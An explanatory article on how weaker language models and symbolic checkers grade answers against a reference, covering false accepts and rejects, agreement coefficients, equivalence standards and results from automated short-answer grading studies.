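# How well weak models judge whether a strong model's answer matches a reference

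## What a grader with a reference answer is asked to do

Reference-guided grading scores free-form answers automatically. A program receives a question, a stored correct answer and somebody's attempt, and decides whether the attempt agrees with the stored answer. Educational researchers developed it for marking students' short answers. AI researchers now use it to score many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing language models, and to supply the reward in some training runs. The grader is often a language model too, and often a cheaper and less capable one than the model being tested. How much that matters depends on how far the grader can rely on the stored answer instead of working out the question itself.

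One question in Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems, asks for the height of a conical flask in which the water is 1 inch deep when the flask stands on its base and 2 inches deep when it stands on its point. The reference answer is 1/2 + √93/6. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered (3 + √93)/6 inches, which is equal because 1/2 is 3/6. Omni-Judge, an inexpensive open-source model that the Omni-MATH team trained to mark answers to the benchmark, returned "incorrect", citing "a mistake in handling the formula or equations". A second grader, GPT-5 mini, converted 1/2 to 3/6 and marked the answer correct. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) gives this example from its audit of disagreements between the two graders.

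Finding the height h takes some geometry. In the upright flask, the water fills everything except a small cone at the top. The volumes of similar cones are proportional to the cubes of their heights, so h³ − (h − 1)³ = 2³. This simplifies to 3h² − 3h − 7 = 0, whose positive root is the answer. Omni-Judge failed to recognize that two expressions were equal, which was all it had to do, since it didn't have to solve the problem itself.

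GPT-5 is the *candidate* here, the model whose answers are being scored. Omni-Judge is the *grader*, and 1/2 + √93/6 is the *reference answer*, which the grader must treat as correct even if it would have reached a different answer itself. Researchers who use the verdict as a training reward usually call the grader a *verifier*. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as a function that takes the question, the response and the reference answer, and outputs 1 if the response is consistent with the reference and 0 if it is not. The grader may receive the whole response, including the reasoning, or only a final answer extracted in a separate step. A grader that receives the whole response must first find the answer in it, and responses in the *VerifyBench* collection average 4,553 tokens (words or pieces of words).

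The task described above is *matching*. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from *reference-free judging*, in which the grader sees only the question and the response. A reference-free judge must decide whether the response belongs to the set of all correct answers to the question, while a matcher must decide whether it is equivalent, in the context of the question, to one given member of that set. In their reference-free prompt, they ask whether the response is correct to the best of the grader's knowledge. In their matching prompt, they tell the grader that it need not assess correctness. The response passes if it contains at least as much information as the reference ("Labrador" passes if the reference is "dog") and any number is within 1% of the reference value.

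Matching an answer to a reference is probably easier than checking directly whether it is correct for most exam questions, but not for all. Suppose a question asks for any network of points and links that contains a closed loop. Finding a loop in the candidate's network is quick. Comparing that network with the reference is slower, and a mismatch wouldn't show that the answer is wrong, since countless other networks would be right. Matching requires a question with one right answer, though its wording can vary. Chandak and colleagues kept 126 of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, dropping those that lacked a single right answer or made no sense without their multiple-choice options.

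### Small graders in current use

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects and uses o3-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, to compare each response with the reference answer. The grader has to allow for equivalent formats, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. At its high-effort setting, o3-mini itself answered only 13.4% of the text-only questions correctly. Ballon and colleagues reused the grading prompt, with one small cut, for GPT-5 mini.

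In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a confidence to each answer, so that a user can discard the doubtful ones. Their grader was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They list it as the grader for TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA, GPQA and MedQA, although in describing the main experiment they say they matched the option letter for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The grader sees the question, the reference and the final answer, without the reasoning, and replies YES or NO. As a check, they regraded four of the datasets with two larger models. Their method still came first, but its error rose from 0.46 to 0.56 under one and 0.59 under the other. Both increases were larger than its original lead of 0.05 over the most basic training method.

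Benchmark builders don't always use the newest model as the grader, either. *JFinBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark that draws on financial certification exams, came out in November 2026 but used GPT-5.1, a model from the previous year, to grade all its model-marked questions. Regrading with the newer Claude Opus 5.5 gave closely matching scores.

People usually choose a small grader to save money, and the case for doing so is stronger in training than in benchmarking. Luo and colleagues describe a training run with 20,000 questions and 32 sampled answers to each, which requires 640,000 verdicts. They used plain string comparison, but a language model doing the same job would have to be cheap. Benchmarks offer a smaller saving. When Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models, most of the cost came from generating the answers. Matching them to the references added little, even with DeepSeek-V3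 (671 billion parameters) as the grader.

The other reason is repeatability. A company can withdraw a model it serves over the internet, and then nobody can reproduce the old scores. An open-weights model, whose parameters anyone can download, stays available. Luo and colleagues run theirs on fixed hardware and always take its most probable output, so the same answer almost always gets the same verdict. But a cheap grader can still be inconsistent. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had models mark the same exam answers three times. Repeated marks from GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model in its family, had a standard deviation of 0.080 of full marks at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.038 at its highest.

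### Three senses of "weak"

All these graders are weak, but not always in the same sense, and results about one kind of weakness do not carry over to another.

A model with fewer parameters costs less to run and fits on local machines, so parameter count matters directly for claims about cost and reproducibility, but it is only loosely related to accuracy. Li and colleagues tested graders with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 4,000 responses in mathematics and the sciences that human experts had labelled. When graders read the full response and could reply with only a few tokens, xVerify-0.5B, a model trained specifically for matching, agreed with the experts on 88.8% of responses. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, sixty-four times as large, agreed on 85.3%. A model's age also matters. Chandak and colleagues found that models of the Llama 2 generation, from 2023, were poor at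 matching, while Qwen3-4B, from 2025, came close to human markers.

A grader can also be weak relative to its candidate, meaning that it does worse on benchmarks. This matters for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The natural measure is the *capability gap*, which is how much better the candidate does than the grader when both answer the questions unaided. Many studies of "small" graders contain hardly any gap. The 8-billion-parameter grader in the work of Luo and colleagues marked candidates with 7 and 8 billion parameters. o3-mini, the grader used by Phan and colleagues, had the highest score in their first published results. Lin reports that cheap graders give the same marks as the most expensive ones when they have the official answer. But the cheap graders were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which Lin notes are small only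 compared with larger models in the same families, and the same two models wrote the answers. No grader in that experiment marked a candidate from a higher tier, so the result is useful for choosing a cheaper grader but doesn't test the effect of a capability gap.

A grader can also be weak because it doesn't know the answer to the question at hand. A large, recent, high-scoring model may be weak in this sense on one question and strong on the next. The claim that a reference can stand in for missing knowledge is about this kind of weakness, and o3-mini on Humanity's Last Exam is a clear case of it. Average scores are a poor test of this claim. If a grader can answer 60% of a benchmark unaided, it can check responses to those questions against what it already knows, so good grading there is little evidence about the reference. Only the remaining 40% test the claim, so an experimenter who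 wants to support it has to report results on those questions separately.

### False accepts, false rejects and agreement

A *false accept* is a wrong answer that the grader passes. A *false reject* is a right answer that it fails, as Omni-Judge did with the flask. A single accuracy figure combines the two errors, so it can hide a high rate of one of them. On the mathematics questions of Li and colleagues, the specialised grader xVerify-9B-C agreed with the experts on 83% of responses but passed only 54% of the right answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a lower accuracy, 78%, but passed 92% of the right answers. The choice between them depends on which error does more harm, which accuracy doesn't measure.

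Accuracy here means raw agreement with a human marker, and raw agreement has a further defect: it flatters a grader when most answers are right. Suppose a strong candidate answers 100 questions, and careful human markers find 90 answers right and 10 wrong. A grader then marks the same answers, with these invented results:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
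| Answer is wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The grader agrees with the humans on 88 + 2 = 90 answers, a raw agreement of 90%. A grader that passed every answer would also reach 90%. This one passes eight of the ten wrong answers, so it is nearly useless for detecting mistakes.

An *agreement coefficient* corrects for this by asking how far the agreement exceeds what chance would produce. With P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement expected by chance, the two common coefficients share one formula:

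(P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coefficients differ in how they calculate P_e. Cohen's kappa uses each marker's own pass rate, here 0.90 for the humans and 0.96 for the grader. Two markers who passed answers at random at those rates would agree with probability 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.868. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. Scott's pi assumes both markers share one underlying pass rate and uses the average, 0.93. Chance agreement is then 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.870, and pi is about 0.23. The rubber stamp gets a kappa of exactly 0 and a pi of −0.05.

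The gap between the coefficients is small in this example, but kappa is always higher than pi when the two pass rates differ, because its chance term is lower by half the square of that difference. Kappa therefore slightly favors graders that are more lenient or more severe than the humans, which is why Chandak and colleagues prefer pi. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, with a rule-based checker supplying the true verdicts, they measured a pi of 0.97 for a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters. The candidate got about half of those problems right, so chance agreement was close to 0.5, and a pi of 0.97 means the matcher agreed with the checker on roughly 98 or 99 of every hundred verdicts.

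Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it depends on the share of the candidate's answers that are right as well as on the grader's error rates. A grader that marks 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers correctly has a kappa of 0.90 if half the candidate's answers are right, but 0.63 if 95% of them are. Kappa therefore tends to fall as candidates approach full marks, even if the grading is no worse, and a low value is hard to interpret without the rates of false accepts and false rejects.

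Lin found a similar problem with the intraclass correlation, a related coefficient for marks on a scale, which gives the share of the variation in marks that comes from the answers rather than from who graded them. It was 0.466 on six questions for which the exam board had published at most a reference answer, and between 0.94 and 0.98 on the groups of questions with fuller marking schemes. The coefficient was low on the six questions because the graders gave all six candidates nearly the same mark on them, which left little variation between answers. Most of these questions were essays or other free writing. The graders disagreed about as much as they did in two of the other groups, with marks for the same answer differing by 0.080 of full marks on average, compared with 0.092 and 0.085.

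## When two answers count as the same

Chandak and colleagues write Q for the question, R for the response, a for the reference answer and A for the set of all correct answers to Q. A judge without a reference must decide whether R ∈ A, while a judge that matches against a reference must decide whether R ≡ a given Q, meaning that R and a have the same meaning in every respect relevant to the question.

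The two tests agree on every possible response only if A contains exactly the answers that are equivalent to a. First, the reference must be correct, or a response could match it and still be wrong. Second, every correct answer must be equivalent to the reference, or the match test could reject a correct response. "Name a prime number between 20 and 30" violates the second condition. The correct answers, 23 and 29, are not equivalent, so a grader whose reference is 23 will fail a candidate that answers 29. A better matcher would also fail it, because the reference is incomplete.

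In mathematics, an equivalence relation has to be symmetric (if x matches y, then y matches x) and transitive (if x matches y and y matches z, then x matches z). Graders used in practice often violate both requirements. The rule that Chandak and colleagues gave their matcher isn't symmetric, because "Labrador" passes when the reference is "dog", but "dog" would fail if the reference were "Labrador". Their 1% tolerance for numbers isn't transitive, because 100.9 is within 1% of 100 and 101.8 is within 1% of 100.9, but 101.8 is not within 1% of 100.

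This does little harm when a grader compares each response with one fixed reference, but it matters when someone sorts many answers into groups. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, wanted reference answers for a large set of machine-written problems that had none. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights OpenAI model, answer each problem eight times, and planned to store the majority answer. To count the votes, they also had the model judge whether each pair of answers was equivalent. Sometimes it judged the first answer equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third. The team therefore kept an "equivalent" verdict only if it fitted well enough with the verdicts on the other six answers. They then merged the answers into groups and stored a reference only if at least five of the eight fell into one group.

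### From identical strings to entailment

The strictest standard in use, exact matching, requires the two strings to be identical. It works for multiple-choice letters but little else, because it treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers. In the results listed in *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026), exact matching averages 57.4% accuracy across four collections of labelled grading decisions.

Programmers usually make the test less strict by removing spaces and ignoring capital letters, which can cause false accepts. One of the examples that Zhao and colleagues used to build their grader asks for the genotype of a corn plant. The reference is AaCCRr and the candidate answered AaCCrr. These are different genotypes because capital and small letters stand for different versions of a gene, but both become aaccrr in lower case.

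Symbolic equality is looser. Two expressions match if they have the same value for every permitted value of their variables, so 3/2 matches 1.5 and x(x + 1) matches x² + x. This test can accept a wrong answer. If the question is "Factor x² − 1" and the reference is (x − 1)(x + 1), the response x² − 1 equals the reference but doesn't answer the question. The test can also reject a correct answer when the question contains a condition. If the question states that x is positive, the response √(x²) equals the reference x. But a checker given only the two expressions, without the condition, would reject the response because they differ at negative values such as x = −3.

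Prose answers need to be compared by meaning, because nobody can list all the ways of wording an answer. Under the paraphrase standard, "water is denser than ice" matches "ice is less dense than water". Older automatic measures approximated this by counting shared words and phrases, but Chandak and colleagues note that the scores correlate only weakly with human judgments. Later measures compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning. Chandak and colleagues cite a 2022 example by Bulian and colleagues. Similarity still doesn't reliably show that two answers mean the same thing. For example, "ice is denser than water" is false, although it contains exactly the same words as "water is denser than ice".

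Even a perfect judge of paraphrase would reject some correct answers. If the question is when people first landed on the Moon and the reference is "1969", then "July 20, 1969" is not a paraphrase, because it contains more information. It passes under the entailment standard, which accepts a response if the reference follows from it. The matching prompt of Chandak and colleagues uses roughly this standard, and educational researchers have applied a similar one to students' answers.

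However, a response that only entails the reference can add a false claim, whereas an equivalent response is true whenever the reference is. For example, "July 4, 1969" entails "1969" even if the day is wrong. A grader given only the year can't detect that error unless it happens to know the date, so it has to judge the extra detail without a reference. A less specific answer such as "in the 1960s" is true if the reference is, but it may be too vague to count as correct, and the reference alone doesn't show how much precision the question requires.

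### How a symbolic checker compares expressions

Math-Verify, a free library from the AI company Hugging Face, is a widely used symbolic checker. Its documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, describes three stages: extraction, parsing and comparison. For example, the checker might compare a reference of 1.5 with a response that ends with \boxed{\dfrac{3}{2}}, which is written in LaTeX, the typesetting language models usually use for mathematics.

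1. *Extraction.* The program searches the response with a series of text patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern fits in several places, the program tries the last one first. It returns the first match that it can convert into an algebraic object, here the fraction inside the box.
2. *Parsing.* A converter turns the LaTeX code into an object in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The code for a fraction becomes the number 3/2, and the program no longer needs to know how the candidate typeset it.
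3. *Comparison.* SymPy tests the object against the one that it built from the reference. The usual method in computer algebra is to subtract one expression from the other and simplify. A result of zero means that they are equal, as with 3/2 − 1.5.

Researchers often run faster tests before using Math-Verify. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) needed to know when a model's provisional answers became the same as its final one. They first removed surrounding spaces and formatting and accepted the pair if the strings were identical, so "p-q" matched "p - q". Otherwise, they replaced variant fraction commands with the standard one, deleted commands that only resize brackets, and passed several versions of each answer to Math-Verify. If any pair of versions passed, they counted the answers as equivalent. This prevents many false rejects caused by formatting,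 but each additional version adds another chance of a false accept.

The weak points are mostly in the first two stages. Aggarwal and colleagues found that SymPy-based checking failed to match −4ni with −4in when the reference had an upright i and the response an italic one. It also failed to match two identical generating functions when one used n as the index of a product and the other used m, and the reference began with the words "The generating function is". In a third case, it failed to match two formulas for the same probability density. Aggarwal and colleagues blame the order of the terms and the way the response wrote its fractions. But SymPy routinely reorders sums and products, so a more likely cause is the conditions on u and v that followed each formula, one of them introduced by the word "for", or the different typesetting of e.

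The verdict can also depend on the software version. In version 0.8.0, Hugging Face changed how Math-Verify handles boxed answers with units or percentages, and responses with more than one box. Two laboratories that both report "Math-Verify accuracy" may therefore have applied slightly different standards.

On the four collections that Zhao and colleagues used, Math-Verify averages 65.8%, about eight points above exact matching. On one of them, VerifierBench, it scores 59.9%, slightly below exact matching at 61.5%. The collections include many answers that aren't mathematical, and algebra doesn't help compare those.

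### When o3 and Math-Verify disagreed

Language models can ignore differences in formatting, but they may misjudge the mathematics. In Principia VerifyBench, Aggarwal and colleagues compared a rule-based grader, Math-Verify, with a language model, o3. The questions come from PrincipiaBench, their benchmark of mathematics, physics and engineering problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Both graders marked answers written by two open-weights OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The team then drew 100 answers that only Math-Verify had passed and 100 that only o3 had passed.

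Eight people labelled 50 cases each, so that every case had two labels. They could choose "Equivalent", "Not Equivalent" or "I don't know". The team kept the 168 cases on which both people gave the same verdict. The published precision and recall correspond to these counts:

| | Only Math-Verify passed it | Only o3 passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: equivalent | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Humans: not equivalent | 88 | 5 | 93 |
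| Total | 93 | 75 | 168 |

o3 was right in 158 cases (94.05%) and Math-Verify in 10 (5.95%). The two percentages must add up to 100, because in every case one grader passed the answer and the other failed it. Neither is an overall accuracy. Math-Verify may be right on nearly all the easy cases where the two agree, and o3 may share some errors with it that this design can't reveal. The result supports a narrower claim, that when the two differ on answers of this kind, o3 is nearly always the one to believe.

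The direction of the errors is more surprising. Math-Verify rejected 70 equivalent answers, which its trouble with formatting would lead one to expect, but it also passed 88 that were not equivalent. All three of the failures that Aggarwal and colleagues work through are false rejects, so they don't explain these. One plausible cause is that the parser reads only part of a complicated answer, and that part agrees with the reference. Whatever the cause, a rule-based checker is not automatically a cautious one. (The equal numbers drawn from each side are a feature of the sample and say nothing about which error is more common in ordinary use.)

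Aggarwal and colleagues also ran other graders on the same 168 cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters, agreed with the humans on 92.3% of them and GPT-OSS-120B on 95.2%, a difference of five cases. Models trained specifically for matching did worse. The 3-billion-parameter version of CompassVerifier agreed with the humans on 81.5% of cases and passed only 65% of the equivalent answers. The 32-billion-parameter version agreed on 91.7%.

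Even in its stronger mode, Qwen3-4B answers only 41% of PrincipiaBench correctly, while the two candidates answer 54% and 58%. It still judged hard cases of equivalence nearly as well as o3 did. Aggarwal and colleagues don't report how it did on the questions it couldn't answer itself, or how it would have graded without the references, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the references helped. The team also discarded 32 of the 200 cases because the two people disagreed or at least one was unsure. This may have made the sample easier by removing the cases in which the meaning of "equivalent" was in doubt.

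### What the question leaves unstated

Whether 1 + 3.14 is the same answer as 1 + π depends on the assignment. The two differ in an exact calculation but are the same in an applied problem where everybody rounds π. Zhao and colleagues use this pair to illustrate an assumption that people apply when they label answers but seldom write down. A fixed tolerance can't settle whether the answers match, because the two numbers differ by only 0.04% and would pass a 1% rule in either setting. Applied to dates, the same rule would accept 1799 as the start of the French Revolution, which began in 1789.

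Whether a missing unit matters also depends on the question. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the answer must be a torque in newton meters. The reference is 6.79 Nm and the candidate answers 6.79. The missing unit is harmless because the question specifies it, but 6.79 would be incomplete if the question left the unit open. Notation can also be ambiguous, so identical strings can be different answers. For example, (0, 1) may be a point in the plane or an interval without its endpoints, a case described in the documentation of a smaller checker on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

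Whether a partial list counts as a match depends on whether the question asks for every answer. If it asks for all solutions of x² = 4 and the candidate gives only 2, the answer is incomplete and a yes-or-no grader should fail it. If it asks for one solution, 2 is a full answer, but a strict matcher will wrongly reject it when the reference lists both 2 and −2. Questions with several parts would also require a grader to decide whether to give partial credit, which is one reason Aggarwal and colleagues removed them from PrincipiaBench.

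A formula can be too general. A candidate asked how many diagonals a hexagon has might answer n(n − 3)/2 for a polygon with n sides. The formula is correct, and substituting n = 6 gives the reference, 9. But the candidate has left that substitution to the grader, and most teachers would want the number. If the question had asked for a method, the general formula would be the better answer.

Some responses give more than one possible answer. "Either 4 or 5" is true whenever "4" is true, but it is less precise and should fail for that reason. "The answer is 4. The answer is 5" is worse because it contradicts itself. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a literal entailment test would pass this response against any reference. An extractor that prefers the last match would read it as 5. Chandak and colleagues did not test how their matchers respond to vague or multiple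 answers offered in the hope that one will pass.

Zhao and colleagues tried to recover such conventions from a grader's mistakes. Their system, AutoVerifier, starts with 5,000 labelled examples and collects those where the grader's verdict differs from the label. It groups the errors by type and has GPT-5.5 draft a rule for each recurring type, with examples where the rule should apply and similar ones where it shouldn't. Mechanical rules become code that returns "correct", "incorrect" or no verdict. Rules that need judgment become advice in the grader's prompt. The system keeps a piece of code only if it makes no new errors on the 5,000 examples. For the torque question, the resulting rule accepts a bare number only if the question specifies the unit and the response contains a single final value. GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model, then grades whatever the code leaves undecided.

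With the standard prompts, GPT-5.4-Mini averaged 91.0% on the four collections. The rewritten prompt raised this to 91.3%, and the code raised it to 93.1%. The code settled 2,665 of the 8,295 cases and agreed with the labels on all of them, including 149 that the language model would have got wrong. A cruder set of shortcuts, such as exact comparison of final answers and numbers, settled 502 cases and agreed with the labels on only 96.4% of them. The language model was particularly weak on hedging and malformed answers. The rules for invalid or conflicting responses accounted for only 207 decisions, yet removing them lowered accuracy more than removing any other group of rules.

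Zhao and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4-Mini with Qwen3-4B, which averaged 89.3% without the code and 91.6% with it. The higher figure is slightly above GPT-5.4-Mini's average with the rewritten prompt alone, so for this pair of models a written set of conventions helped about as much as the stronger grader.

These percentages measure agreement with the people who labelled the collections, including their habits. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements, 20 from each collection, and attributed 53 to ambiguous questions, several valid answers or doubtful labels, and 27 to grader errors. They made these judgments themselves and had an interest in the outcome, but even a count much less generous to the grader would attribute a good part of the apparent error rate to disagreement about the standard. A stronger grader can't remove that part, because neither the question nor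 the reference contains the information it would need.

### When checking correctness is easier than matching

The argument that matching is easier than grading without a reference is that the grader has less to work out. To judge an answer to an integral without a reference, it must evaluate the integral or follow the candidate's derivation. With a reference, it can just compare two expressions. Chandak and colleagues cite programs like Math-Verify as evidence, since it's possible to write a dependable program that compares an expression with a stored number, but much harder to write one that decides whether an arbitrary expression answers an arbitrary question. Principia VerifyBench suggests that such comparison programs are dependable for simple answers but much less so for elaborate ones.

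The more the two answers differ in form, the less work the reference saves the grader. They may differ only by a space, or the candidate may return the integral unevaluated. In the second case the two values are equal, but to show this the grader has to do the integral, or at least approximate it numerically, and so loses most of the advantage of having a reference.

Chandak and colleagues also point out that the advantage reverses for the question that asks for any network, or *graph*, with a closed loop. One can check for a loop by repeatedly deleting points that have fewer than two links. If any points remain when no more can be deleted, the graph contains a loop. The time this takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the graph.

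Comparing the candidate's graph with a reference graph is a different problem, because the two may be the same graph with the points named differently. Graphs X and Y are *isomorphic* if some renaming π turns X into Y, so that points u and v are linked in X exactly when π(u) and π(v) are linked in Y. With n points there are n! renamings, which for 20 points is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Good algorithms avoid trying them all, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to finish in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by some fixed power of n.

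Nobody has proved that graph isomorphism is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, although Chandak and colleagues call it that. In November 2026, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz gave an algorithm in *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* whose running time is n raised to a power proportional to log n. This is slower than polynomial time but far faster than trying every renaming. *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026) describes graph isomorphism as long known to be easy in practice, thanks to programs such as Nauty.

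Some graph questions have a single right answer, and matching an answer to the reference can then be manageable. For example, a chemistry question might ask for the structure of a particular organic compound, which can be treated as a graph with atoms as points and bonds as links. A carbon atom bonds to at most four others. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz note that when no point has more than some fixed number of links, an older algorithm by Eugene Luks can decide in polynomial time whether two graphs are isomorphic.

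The counterexample therefore holds for worst cases, but slow comparison is rarely the problem in a benchmark. The loop question is unsuitable for matching because, like the question about primes, it has more than one valid answer. Chandak and colleagues suggest storing as many distinct valid answers as possible for such questions. That is easy for the primes question, which has two, but hopeless for the loop question, since infinitely many graphs are valid. For computer code they suggest running the program, and for open-ended work, grading against a list of criteria. For the loop question, a few lines of code can test the property directly, without a reference answer.

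## What automated grading of students' short answers has shown

A teacher marking short written answers, like a benchmark builder, has one model answer and many attempts that say roughly the same thing in different words. Education researchers have tried for more than twenty years to automate the comparison, a task they call *automated short-answer grading*. The answers range from a phrase to a few sentences. People have marked large collections of them one by one, so researchers can see which answers automated graders get wrong as well as how many.

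### The 2013 shared task

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams run their language-processing systems on the same data. Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, set nine teams the job of grading students' answers to science questions. One collection, Beetle, has about 3,000 answers to 56 questions on basic electricity, which students typed to a tutoring program. The other, SciEntsBank, has about 10,000 answers to 197 questions across 15 areas of school science. Each system saw the question, a reference answer and the student's one or two sentences, and chose one of five labels:

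- *correct*: a complete and correct paraphrase of the reference
- *partially correct but incomplete*: some of the reference's content, but not all
- *contradictory*: the answer explicitly contradicts the reference
- *irrelevant*: about the subject, but without the necessary information
- *non-domain*: no subject content at all, such as "I don't know"

One question asks how the student separated salt from water. The reference answer is "The water was evaporated, leaving the salt", and the student answer "The water dried up and left the salt" counts as correct.

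The organizers also wanted to attract researchers who worked on entailment, so they recast the task as an entailment test. Students tend to leave out information already in the question, while reference answers often repeat it. The organizers therefore joined the question to the student's answer and asked whether the two together entail the reference. In one example question, Georgia has a brown mineral and a black one and wants to know which is harder. The reference answer is that the harder mineral will scratch the other, so if the black one is harder, the brown one will have a scratch. A student who writes only that the harder one will scratch the other omits the colors, but the question includes them, so the combined text can still entail the reference.

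The organizers applied this entailment test by hand to a sample of answers. Only answers labeled "correct" passed, but some "correct" answers failed because the markers had given credit for things the students assumed but did not write. On that sample, a perfect judge of entailment would have falsely accepted no answers and falsely rejected some.

They also removed some questions from SciEntsBank, including those that asked for any one of several unrelated examples, because such questions don't fit the entailment test. The dataset meets the requirement that every right answer be equivalent to the reference because these questions were removed, so scores on the remaining questions can't show what happens when a reference is one of several right answers.

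There were three kinds of test. Systems graded new answers to questions they had trained on, answers to new questions in familiar subjects, and (in SciEntsBank only) answers in subjects they had never seen. The main score was weighted F1. For each label, precision is the share of answers given that label that deserve it, recall is the share of deserving answers that get it, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The weighted score averages F1 over the labels in proportion to how common each one is. ETS2, the system with the best average over all the tests, had these scores on SciEntsBank, shown with two other entrants and a simple baseline that relied on word overlap:

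| | New answers | New questions | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS2 | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.434 |
| CoMeT | 0.598 | 0.299 | 0.252 |
| SoftCardinality | 0.537 | 0.492 | 0.471 |
| Word overlap | 0.435 | 0.402 | 0.396 |

ETS2 was far ahead of word overlap on familiar questions and significantly behind it on new ones, probably because a system with marked answers to the same question can learn which phrases earn credit and needs the reference much less. On a new question, it has almost nothing but the reference to go on. The left-hand column therefore mostly measures learning from marked examples, while the other two are closer to the kind of matching done in AI benchmarks. SoftCardinality, whose designers put most weight on text similarity, did worse on familiar questions and best on new subjects. When the organizers reduced the labels to right and wrong, only four of the nine systems beat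 word overlap on average.

### GPT-4 with the reference withheld

A general-purpose language model can grade without marked examples, and its training may already cover the science. Kortemeyer (2023), in *Performance of the Pre-Trained Large Language Model GPT-4*, had GPT-4 grade the test answers from both collections as right or wrong, with and without the reference. On Beetle, F1 was higher without it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores are of historical interest, but the comparison still shows how easy it is to misread the effect of providing a reference.

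| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong answers passed | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle, with reference | 0.657 | 0.572 | 0.611 | 21% | 70% |
| Beetle, without | 0.581 | 0.739 | 0.651 | 38% | 67% |
| SciEntsBank, with reference | 0.788 | 0.705 | 0.744 | 14% | 80% |
| SciEntsBank, without | 0.697 | 0.768 | 0.731 | 24% | 76% |

Kortemeyer reports the first three columns. The last two follow from them and from the numbers of right and wrong answers in the test sets. On both collections, GPT-4 agreed with the human markers about three points more often when it had the reference. This gain does not show in F1 on Beetle because Kortemeyer computed F1 only for the label "correct", so wrong answers that GPT-4 correctly failed do not count towards it. Without the reference, GPT-4 was more lenient and passed more right answers and more wrong ones, which raised its F1.

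Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *S-GRADES*, a collection of 14 grading datasets, interpret the result as a sign that GPT-4 relied more on its training than on the material in the prompt. That is plausible for school science, where GPT-4 could work out most answers itself. But the two prompts also set different standards. With the reference, an answer had to be a "complete and correct paraphrase" of it to pass, while without the reference it had to be "correct and comprehensive". An answer can meet the second standard without paraphrasing the reference. Kortemeyer ran each condition once and changed both the information and the standard between them, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

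GPT-4 probably lacked familiarity with how these markers graded more than it lacked knowledge of science. RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model that other researchers had trained on marked answers from these collections, reached an F1 of 0.81 on SciEntsBank and 0.91 on Beetle in 2021. Those figures mix familiar and new questions, which favours RoBERTa-large, but a model that small is unlikely to know more about circuits than GPT-4. Later general-purpose models have not closed the gap. The best F1 that Seuti and Ray Choudhury found on the two collections was 0.72, with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

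### Which answers are hard to grade

An average score doesn't show whether a grader's errors are spread evenly or pile up on certain answers. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, looked into this by borrowing a method from exam design. Item response theory estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the "students" were 17 open-weights models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, and each "question" was a student's answer that the model had to label. The models saw the question and the reference and chose among the five labels of 2013. The basic formula is

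P(grader i labels answer j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θᵢ is the grader's ability and bⱼ is the answer's difficulty. If they are equal, the grader has a 50% chance of choosing the label that the human markers chose. If ability exceeds difficulty by 2, the chance is 88%, and if it falls short by 2, it is 12%. Cong and colleagues added a third term inside the brackets for each pairing of grader and question, because a model may be unusually good or bad at one question whatever the student wrote. They then sorted the answers by estimated difficulty into five equal groups. These are the results for five of the graders on SciEntsBank:

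| Grader | All answers | Hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.8% | 4.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 49.9% | 5.8% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 44.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.9% | 2.1% |

The overall scores are low. Eight of the 17 models were right on fewer than 40% of answers, and they would have done better by calling every answer "correct".

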